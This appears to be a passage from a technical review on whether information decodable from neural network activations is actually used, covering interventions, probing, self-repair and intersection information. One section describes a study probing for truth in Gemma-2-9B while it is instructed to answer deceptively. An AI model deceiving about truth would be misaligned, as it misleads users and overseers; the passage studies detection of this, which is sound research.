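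This doesn't show which information in the component made the difference, because the swap transfers everything the component carries. If all later computation goes through a layer, swapping the whole layer simply reproduces the other run's output. An interchange intervention narrows the test by swapping only the part thought to encode the condition. If that part is a direction v of length 1, the patched response is

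r′ = r_B + (v·r_A − v·r_B) v.

In each swap, the activations r_B keep everything except their value along v, which comes from r_A. The researcher proposes an algorithm the network might follow and uses it to predict the network's output after each swap. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. The paper also uses distributed alignment search, which trains v so that the swaps have the predicted effect.

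In network B, swapping h3 and h4 together makes the output match the motion of the object in the other run with 100% accuracy. If we swap only h4, the output matches only when the two objects have the same texture. Accuracy then falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing, although h4 is one of the two units the network relies on. A null result can therefore mean that the researcher swapped too few units.

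### Did the intervention change the right thing?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the completeness and selectivity of interventions. Completeness (C) is how fully an intervention erases or changes the target condition, and selectivity (S) is how little it changes other conditions. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

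They tested interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door", where the model has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target was whether the subject is singular or plural. The other condition was the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys", which should have no effect on the verb. Separate probes, trained on other sentences, measured both conditions before and after each intervention. The last layer gave these results for four of the six methods:

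| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations to the other value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Moves activations to the other value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative projection | Erases the condition | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the condition | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative projection, but pushes the activations across each classifier's boundary instead of removing the direction. In most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy on the verb from 98.6% to nearly zero. More reliable interventions generally had larger effects, so a weak effect after erasure may reflect a weak intervention. In layers 1 to 9, however, the methods based on nonlinear probes were more reliable than AlterRep. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode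 grammatical number less linearly in those layers.

The low completeness of erasure may partly be a problem of measurement. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to activations from which grammatical number has been erased. The probes were not trained on such activations, so their outputs may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues think this lack of a corresponding input probably explains why erasure does badly. If so, a better erasure method would not easily fix the problem.

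### When later layers compensate

A network may change its later computation in response to an intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this by deleting single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. Self-repair is the part of a lost direct effect that later changes make up for:

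self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda deleted each head of Pythia-1B by resampling its output on a million tokens of the model's training text, and found many heads whose deletion lowered the score by less than their direct effect. They found self-repair in several other models too. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after a deletion.

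Some components normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Self-repair also comes from a rescaling step near the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If deleting a head makes the stream smaller, the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may cause 30% of self-repair, but stress that the figure is rough.

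Rescaling is a side effect of the arithmetic, so self-repair need not mean that the network has learned to cope with damage. Self-repair also depends on how the researcher deletes the head. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a smaller model mattered most. Setting the head to zero increased the amplification on all of these tokens, while resampling increased it on 91% of them. Deletion can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause, and the network has not been trained to respond to them.

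An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused problems that later disappeared. Sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits, so the immediate disruption didn't show that singing required that region.

### The subspace illusion

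Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along a single direction can also give a misleading positive result. Their smallest example takes a number x and has three hidden units, with activations

h = (x, 0, x) and output y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at zero for every input.

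Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the activations' component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units, with its value from a run on 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, although the third unit is still 1. The difference between the runs along v came from the first unit. The swap added part of that difference to the second unit, which changed the output through a path the network doesn't normally use.

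Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The nonlinear stage of layer 8, which lies between these heads, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the name's position in that stage, and another in the residual stream. They measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

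| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole nonlinear stage | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that stage | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The nonlinear stage turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the output. The learned direction lay partly in these dimensions, and its effect mostly vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed that part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

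Wu and colleagues objected that this test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, but the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove that part and swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that such effects just reflect how a network arranges its activations. They also regard a 4% success rate as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the nonlinear stage.

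Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the model's preference rather than counting changed answers. Several components often contribute to one decision, so a component that shifts the preference by half may matter even if it can't change the answer on its own. They also acknowledged that calling one direction in the three-unit network the real one is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles.

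Wu and colleagues are right that the disconnected part of a direction doesn't by itself show that a result is spurious. But swapping the whole nonlinear stage is a separate test that doesn't rely on the disconnected part. The swap transferred everything the stage had computed in the other run, including any information about position, and if anything it slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. So in ordinary runs, this stage doesn't pass on the information that the learned direction seemed to carry.

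### Why the translation needs limits

A straight direction may fail to capture a condition that the network encodes nonlinearly, as with motion in network B. A researcher could instead use any function to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm, swap a variable there, and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some such translation exists between any neural network and any algorithm, so finding one is not evidence of how the network works.

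Network A shows how this can happen. It outputs h1, the shape, and ignores colour. A different algorithm could compute u = shape XOR colour, keep colour as a second variable, and output u XOR colour. This algorithm also outputs the shape, because colour cancels out, but its last step requires colour. We can translate network A's layer into these variables by setting u = h1 XOR h2 and colour = h2.

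Suppose we now swap in a different colour while holding u fixed. When we translate back, h2 changes, but so does h1, because h1 must equal u XOR colour. The network's output flips, as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100% for an account in which colour plays a causal role, although the network has no path from colour to its output. The output flipped because the translation changed h1, the shape unit, whenever we changed the colour.

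Requiring linear translations would rule out this trick, but it would also prevent us from isolating motion in network B. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without such a restriction there is no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. Observers have the same problem when they choose a family of probes, and testing cause and effect doesn't remove it. A claim about whether the network uses the condition therefore has to include an assumption about how the network encodes it.

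### What makes an intervention convincing

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component affects the output and showing what the component does. To show what it does, they recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and predicting what an intervention should and should not affect. Suppose network B computes motion from h3 and h4. Flipping either unit alone should then change the output, flipping both should leave it unchanged, and changing h1, h2 or h5 should do nothing. Deleting h3 would also matter if network B simply output texture, but then flipping both units would change the output, and it does not.

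On real networks, a positive result needs a comparison with an equally large random change, as in amnesic probing, and a check that the intervention left other conditions intact. If the researcher trained a direction to produce the effect, Wu and colleagues insist on testing it on examples not used in training. They criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only force one particular answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping activations closer to normal by not replacing them with zero, or by holding the final rescaling fixed during the intervention.

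A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the condition or the intervention may have missed it. The result is more convincing if the same method succeeds on a condition the network is known to use, if deleting likely backups together also has no effect, and if later layers don't recover what the researcher erased. Even then, a linear method tests only for linear use. In network B, a researcher would have to swap h3 and h4 together, or use a nonlinear intervention, to discover that the output depends on motion.

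## How far do decodable and used information diverge in trained networks?

Network A uses only one of the four conditions that an observer can decode from the five-unit layer. But that layer is an artificial example, so it doesn't show how wide the gap is in networks trained on data. Measuring that gap requires testing both what probes can decode from a network and what the network depends on. Using amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation, across six properties, between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the network depended on it. In other experiments, the two measures agreed closely at one layer and diverged almost completely a few layers later.

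### Properties that training did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, in another every subject was singular, and in a third every object was singular. A property that never varies can't help a network tell the answers apart, so training put no pressure on these networks to use it. Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to detect the property in sentences where it did vary. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained on ordinary sets of equal size.

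These are the probe accuracies for one of the four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In all four designs, holding the property constant changed decoding accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start of the network, which had already been trained on other text. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was similar whether or not the training task could use the property. Decoding accuracy for the subject's number was 68.5% after ordinary training and 69.1% after training with singular subjects only.

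Ravichander and colleagues found the same result on a simpler task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, independently of the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. With fewer hidden units, the network did its task equally well but the probe did worse. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

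These results show that a property can be decodable even when the task doesn't require it, but they don't quite show that the trained networks ignored the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to present-tense ones, because the two tenses have different word embeddings, and the experiment included no intervention to test this.

### When the task requires the property

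*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a task that a network can't do without information about grammatical number. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", where the correct verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Linear probes recovered almost all the information about the number of nouns and visible verbs in every layer. At the position of the hidden verb, they recovered none of it before the first layer and nearly all of it by the middle layers.

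Lasri and colleagues then erased grammatical number with iterative projection. BERT became worse at choosing the verb, and the damage closely tracked how much number information was still missing at the verb's position in later layers. Erasing from nouns the directions that probes had learned from verbs did no harm, and neither did the reverse. The damage therefore came from losing number in particular, and BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs.

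This is among the clearest cases of a network using what a probe finds, but it holds only at certain layers. Erasing grammatical number from the noun hurt BERT's performance only up to layer 8, although a probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly in all twelve layers. The last four layers therefore contain a copy that no longer matters for this task. At the hidden verb, the number was decodable by about layer 7, but erasing it hurt performance only in the last few layers. After an earlier erasure, BERT could still recover the number from the rest of the sentence.

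Much of this information reached the verb's position indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun over a range of layers, but by up to about 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the noun. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) also studied subject-verb agreement in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, and concluded that existing ways of scoring probes can't identify the words whose representations contain the relevant information.

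*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a small language model, into separate features. Removing certain "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce a singular verb. The corresponding "singular" features had weaker effects, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. A probe would not reveal this asymmetry, since detecting that a noun is plural is the same as detecting that it isn't singular. Plural nouns also activated some features that did not affect the verb, so even when a network uses a distinction, it may not use every feature that reflects it.

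### A network that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing and activation patching throughout a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional summary token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy on test images.

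Researchers swapped a token's activations between runs on two images with different counts and trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Layers | Count decodable from an object's token | Swapping that token changes the answer | Count decodable from the summary token | Swapping that token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | poorly | yes, if it adds or removes an object | poorly | no |
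| Middle | weakly, but rising | yes | over 90% | no |
| Final | over 90% | no | yes | yes |

The effect in the middle layers is surprising because it occurs even for an object that is in both images. If one image shows a square and a rectangle and the other shows only the square, moving the square's token from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2. So the square's token must carry some information about the total. This information is imprecise, since moving one object's token from a run with three objects into a run with that object alone raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

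This imprecision makes it less surprising that a weakly decodable token can change the answer. The probe has to pick the exact count out of ten possibilities, while the swap only has to change which of two neighbouring counts the network favours. A token that roughly indicates "more objects" could be enough to change the answer but not to identify the exact count. The probes also had only 750 training images for tokens of 768 activations, so some of their low accuracy may come from a lack of examples. In the early layers, we shouldn't expect any single token to reveal the count, because the network has hardly begun to combine the patches.

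The opposite mismatch, where the count is highly decodable but swapping it has no effect, is harder to attribute to a weak probe. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still adding information from the object tokens to the summary token, so a count swapped in there doesn't last. By the final layers this transfer is over, so the count in the object tokens has no further effect. They call this account preliminary, and it rests on one trained network, very simple images and 20 image pairs.

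A network's architecture can guarantee that some information goes unused. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* tested another vision transformer whose output stage reads only the summary token. Changing the other tokens at the last layer therefore had no effect on the output for any of the 1,024 images. This would hold regardless of what a probe could decode from those tokens.

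### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe direction can combine several signals, only some of which affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. A direction in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the whole direction changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements.

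They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and the probe has weights w, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ),

where h is the layer's state. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, which is how heavily the probe weights the feature, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature's activation. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give about 2.

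Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, the shared features were chosen partly because the output was sensitive to them, so a larger effect is expected. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only features.

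A comparison of groups of 16 features helps to separate the effects of the different selection rules:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features with the largest probe weights | 6.1% |
| Features to which the output was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Sensitivity alone was a poor guide, so it can't fully explain the effect of the shared features. The group with the largest effect was the one Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining the probe's weights with how active each feature was, without using the model's answers. The features that produced the probe's readings therefore did influence the model. The misleading ranking used the weights alone, which can place a rarely active feature near the top, so the results support a narrower conclusion than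 the paper's title suggests.

It is also unclear whether these features carry information about truth to the output. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any intervention. Its answers therefore depended little on whether the statements were true, even though true and false statements could be told apart almost perfectly at layer 20. Removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", so the features might mainly push the model towards answering "True".

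### Directions from vision in text-only reasoning

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. They subtracted a model's average representation of images from its average representation of text, and removed the resulting direction while the model solved text-only problems. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on following directions around a grid by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on evaluating logical expressions by 5.6 points. A probe given only the layer's value along that direction distinguished the two kinds of problem with 100% accuracy. Probing and intervention therefore identified the same layer.

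I think this agreement is weaker than it looks. The two kinds of problem use different words, and a probe with access to the full state could separate them perfectly in all 32 layers. In the early layers, the vision direction beat random directions by at most about one standard deviation. The probe detected which task the prompt belonged to, whereas the intervention was meant to remove spatial information. Before any intervention, the model's accuracy in one set of tests was only about 41% on navigation and 39% on logic. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so some of the drop may reflect invalid answers.

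BAGEL, another model in the study, has separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. In its late layers, a probe using the direction from the understanding pathway reached 73% accuracy, clearly better than probes using random directions. But removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than other tasks, while removing the direction from the generation pathway harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than other tasks.

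Zhang and colleagues then removed the 16 main dimensions of the difference between text and images in the understanding pathway. Accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the other tasks. So the network depends on this part of its activity, but the spatial information is mixed with information that other tasks need, and these interventions could not separate the two.

### The same information under different readouts

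A large change in a layer may barely affect the output because its effects cancel. Suppose a change in the input alters unit k by δₖ, and the output score changes by ℓₖ for each small increase in that unit. To a first approximation, the score changes by

τ = Σ ℓₖ δₖ.

A probe can detect the changes δₖ even if the positive and negative terms in this sum almost cancel. To measure cancellation, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* divides the units into two groups, with contributions U₁ and U₂, and calculates

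R = (U₁ + U₂)² / (U₁² + U₂²).

R is above 1 if the groups push the output in the same direction and below 1 if they oppose each other. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 have a net effect of 1 and give R = 1/13.

In a classifier of pet photographs, the two groups were the units that counted for the predicted breed and those that counted against it. Across 444 images, R averaged 1.089 for changes to the animal and 0.906 for changes to the background. The classifier therefore suppressed the background partly through cancellation, not just by discarding it in earlier layers. But the effect is modest, and the groups opposed each other in only 266 of the 444 images.

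The same change can also have opposite effects in different contexts. In the study's test of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a question was presented in two ways with the same possible answers. Inserting the same change into the activations shifted the model's preference between the answers by an average of +0.0065 with one presentation and −0.0018 with the other. These effects are very small and come from 52 pairs of names, and in Llama-3.2-1B the effect depended on the choice of answer words instead. Still, they show that whether a network uses information, and in which direction, can depend on the question as well as the layer.

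### Five causes of mismatch

Decodable information can fail to affect the output for at least five reasons, each of which calls for a different follow-up test.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of training | Tense in networks trained only on the past tense | Changing the condition in the input has no effect on the output |
| Copy left over after use | A noun's number in BERT's last layers | The same intervention has an effect in earlier layers |
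| Not yet read | The count in the summary token's middle layers | The intervention has an effect once later layers can't overwrite it |
| Redundancy | Several parts of a layer that each reveal the condition | Removing the copies together has an effect, but removing one does not |
| Readout unlike the probe | Number directions learned from verbs and applied to nouns | Changing the condition along another direction, or nonlinearly, has an effect |

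The network doesn't use by-products or leftover copies at that point. With the other three causes, it may depend on the condition even though the test found no effect. Counting highly decodable conditions with no measured effect would therefore tend to overstate how much information goes unused.

An observer can easily show that a hidden layer holds redundant information. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* divided a hidden layer in each of two language models into four blocks with no units in common. Any one block was enough to distinguish whether two named people had the same attribute, with perfect ranking within each of 256 pairs of names. However, the network does not necessarily use more than one of these copies.

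*Refit the Probe* (2026) comes closer to showing that redundancy matters to the network. Removing a single probe direction hurt performance more than removing any of 200 random directions with similar variance, but did not erase the target information. A small drop in performance after such a removal may therefore understate how much the network depends on that information. As the title suggests, training a new probe after the removal would check whether the information can still be decoded.

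The evidence for redundancy in Emu3, another model in the multimodal study, did not hold up. Removing the vision direction from either early or late layers harmed much the same tasks, which suggested two copies of the spatial information. But when Zhang and colleagues recalculated the direction from real photographs instead of artificial image tokens, only the effect in early layers remained.

Timing and redundancy can also overlap. In the middle layers of the counting network, swapping the summary token may fail because later layers overwrite it, which they can do only because the object tokens still supply the original count. Swapping the summary token alone can't separate the two causes. Researchers would also have to block what the object tokens add later.

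### Why there is no general rate of divergence

The share of decodable information that a network uses depends on which conditions the observer counts. There are 65,534 ways to sort the sixteen objects in the five-unit example into two non-empty groups. Each object has its own pattern of activations, so the layer determines all of these conditions. Network A's output matches only two of them, shape and its opposite. An observer who tested only shape would find no divergence, one who tested the four named properties would find it in three, and one who tested every possible condition would find it in all but two.

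Real networks can be tested under even more conditions, and researchers don't choose those conditions at random. Lasri and colleagues chose a task that requires grammatical number, while Ravichander and colleagues made properties useless for the task. An average of their results would mostly reflect those choices.

The divergence also depends on where and how it is measured. In the final layers, the count in an object's token is decodable but has no measured effect, while the count in the summary token is both decodable and used. A rate of divergence for the whole network would depend on whether one counted tokens, layers or the condition as a whole. A different probe or intervention could also change the result for any of these.

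The measurements also lack a common scale. In the truth experiment, subtracting the share of flipped answers from the separation score would not measure unused information, because the number of flips depends on how close each answer was to changing as well as on how much information the intervention removed.

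## Can used information be measured in bits?

If used information could be measured in bits, dividing it by the information a layer holds would give the fraction that the network uses. Neuroscientists have proposed one such measure, called intersection information. In their experiments, they often know the stimulus, the response of some neurons and the animal's choice on every trial, but not the wiring that connects them.

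### Information that reaches the choice

Let S be the stimulus, R the recorded response and C the choice. If I(S;R) and I(R;C) are both positive, the response carries information about the stimulus and about the choice, but these two pieces of information may be unrelated. Suppose an animal sees an object that varies in shape and colour. The response reveals the object's shape and whether the animal is alert, while the animal picks one of four options according to the object's colour and its own alertness. If shape, colour and alertness are independent and each has two equally likely values, any two of S, R and C share 1 bit. The bit shared by S and R is the object's shape, which has no effect on the choice.

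Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, handle such cases with partial information decomposition. Here it splits the information that S and R together carry about C into four parts:

I(C;(S,R)) = shared + unique to S + unique to R + synergistic.

The shared part is available from either S or R alone, while the synergistic part is available only from both together. The part unique to S is stimulus information that reaches the choice without appearing in the recorded response, perhaps through other neurons. The part unique to R comes from something other than the stimulus, such as attention or a habit of turning left.

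Mutual information alone doesn't determine the sizes of these parts. I(S;C) is the shared part plus the part unique to S, I(R;C) is the shared part plus the part unique to R, and the total is the sum of all four. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part separately. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Pica and colleagues use a definition from 2014, in which the shared information is

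SI(C:{S;R}) = max [I_q(S;R) − I_q(S;R|C)].

The maximum runs over all joint distributions q that keep the observed relations between S and C and between R and C, while the relation between S and R can change. Critics of this definition argue that it overestimates shared information because it can introduce correlations between the sources.

Shared information about the choice is not enough by itself, because even two independent sources can share information about a target. Let S and R be independent fair bits, and let C be 1 only when both are 1. Under this definition, S and R share 0.31 bits about C, although R carries no information about S. Pica and colleagues therefore calculate the shared information twice, with the choice as the target and then with the stimulus as the target, and take the smaller value:

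I_II(S;R;C) = min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})}.

In the example, the second term is zero because what R and C share about S can't exceed I(S;R). Intersection information is never larger than I(S;R), I(R;C) or I(S;C), and recording more features of the response can't lower it. Intersection information is also zero for the animal whose choice depends on colour and alertness.

### Intersection information in the five-unit layer

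We can apply the measure to an artificial network by treating the condition as the stimulus and the network's output as the choice. Network A outputs shape and network B outputs motion.

| Condition and units | Bits held | Intersection information in A | Intersection information in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape in h5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour in h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texture in h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
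| Motion in h3 and h4 together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In network A, the shape, h1 and the output are always equal, so they share the whole bit whichever one is the target. Colour gets zero because it is independent of the output. The measure distinguishes the two networks, which no analysis of the conditions and activations alone could do. It also finds motion in network B, which a logistic probe missed.

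It also assigns 1 bit to h5, the unconnected copy of h1, because both units have the same joint distribution with the shape and the output. A formula that takes only this distribution as input gives both units the same value. More generally, Liardi and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce equivalent distributions, and that no purely statistical measure can distinguish between such mechanisms.

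The problem is worse for whole layers. If R determines the condition exactly, it contains all the information that the output has about the condition, so the intersection information equals I(S;C). A layer that keeps all inputs distinct determines every condition, so all such layers in a network get the same value. An observer could calculate it from the inputs and outputs without recording any layer. Correlation between conditions also inflates the value. If shape and colour matched in 80% of objects, colour in h2 would get 0.28 bits in network A because the output would then predict the colour.

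Intersection information can also be zero for a feature that contributes to the task. In network B, h4 alone carries no information about motion, so its intersection information is zero. But if we hold h4 at zero, the output follows texture instead of motion, and accuracy on motion falls to 50%. Pica and colleagues write that features with zero intersection information cannot contribute to the task, but this does not hold for any feature that is informative only in combination with others.

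### Readout in the cortex

Intersection information is more useful for brains because neurons are noisy and animals make mistakes. An experimenter can check whether an animal tends to choose wrongly on the trials where the neural response misrepresents the stimulus. If the animal were always right, its choice would always match the stimulus and this comparison would be impossible.

In one data set that Pica and colleagues analysed, rats distinguished textures with their whiskers and were right 76.9% of the time. The researchers calculated two features from the activity of 299 neurons in the rats' somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. One feature was based on the timing of the neurons' electrical spikes and the other on the number of spikes. In a second data set, mice reported whether a sound came from the left or the right.

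| Recording | Stimulus information (bits) | Intersection information (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, spike timing | 0.0090 | 0.0070 | about 80% |
| Rats, spike rate | 0.0085 | 0.0030 | about 30% |
| Mice, auditory cortex | 0.0100 | 0.0023 | 24% |
| Mice, posterior parietal cortex | 0.0050 | 0.0036 | 73% |

Timing and rate carried about the same amount of information about texture, but the rats' choices reflected far more of the information in timing. The comparison between areas of the mouse brain is less clear. Intersection information was higher in the parietal cortex, and its ratio to stimulus information was three times as high. But the ratio was higher partly because the estimated stimulus information there was half as large, and that difference in stimulus information was not statistically significant. The two ratios also have standard errors of 11 and 24 percentage points.

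In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024) followed eight mice as they learned to lick when a pole was in one position and not when it was in another. Neurons carried information about the pole's position from the start of training, but almost none about the choice until later. The ratio of intersection to stimulus information rose with learning to above 0.75. Better performance could raise intersection information by itself, because choices then match the stimulus more often, so the researchers selected trials to keep performance at 75% at every stage. Intersection information still rose. But they calculated the ratio only for neurons with significant intersection information, so it doesn't describe the whole area.

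Using *MINT*, a software toolbox for such analyses, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) found a ratio of about 90% for single neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that were distinguishing tones. This is much higher than the 24% in the earlier auditory recordings, but the task was different and the researchers had selected neurons that carried information relevant to it. A ratio from one task and one sample of neurons is therefore weak evidence of how much of an area's information the brain uses in general.

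For larger groups of neurons, there are too few trials to estimate how often each joint pattern of activity occurs, so Lorenz and colleagues first trained a nonlinear classifier to decode the tone and then used its output as R. The resulting estimate in bits depends on the choice of classifier, as V-information does. For single neurons, direct estimates were about 20% higher than estimates from the classifier.

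The gap between stimulus information and intersection information widened as the researchers added neurons. About 23 neurons would account for the mice's accuracy if measured by stimulus information, and about 34 if measured by intersection information. Both figures are extrapolations, since each group had only 20 neurons.

Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, used the measure to compare two explanations of confirmation bias. Thirty people saw twelve discs, one after another, and then estimated the centre of the distribution the discs' positions came from. After the sixth disc, they either judged whether the centre lay to the left or right of a line or received a cue about it. The next two discs influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with that judgement or cue. The brain might encode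 conflicting evidence less precisely, or it might encode it equally well but use it less.

Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, made with magnetoencephalography, supported the second explanation. In visual areas of the parietal cortex, the researchers found no significant difference in how much information the activity carried about agreeing and conflicting discs, but intersection information was higher for the agreeing discs. The difference in intersection information tended to be larger in people whose estimates were more biased.

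The evidence for equal encoding is fairly good after a cue but weak after people's own judgements. Park and colleagues measured components of the activity separately and averaged the results, so they could have missed a difference in the components' joint activity. The parietal cortex might also be like h5. Intersection information can't exceed the information that the final estimate carries about a disc, and the estimate carried less information about conflicting discs. An area that merely held a copy of the evidence could therefore show the same pattern, so Park and colleagues describe the measure as correlative.

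### Available and used information in a language model

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, measure used information without the decomposition. Let V be the right answer to a question (not a family of readouts, as in V-information), H the hidden state where the model has to answer, and Y the candidate answer to which the model gives the highest score. They define

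available information = I(V;H), used information = I(V;Y),

and call the second divided by the first the routing efficiency. The data processing inequality keeps it between 0 and 1. Their used information is the same quantity as I(S;C), to which intersection information reduces when a layer determines the condition, so it too describes the network's output and not any particular layer.

Karim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on two tasks that a person would find easy. In one, the prompt assigned a word to each of two names, with filler text after each assignment, and the model had to recall the word for the first name. In the other, the prompt assigned three words in turn to the same name, and the model had to recall the first. The filler repeated a wrong answer twelve times. There were about 50 candidate words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. They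 trained a linear probe on the last layer and tested it on prompts where the model had chosen a wrong candidate.

| Task | Filler | Model's accuracy among candidates | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 tokens | 25.5% | 73.9% |
| Two names | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of three words | 256 tokens | 7.4% | 35.4% |
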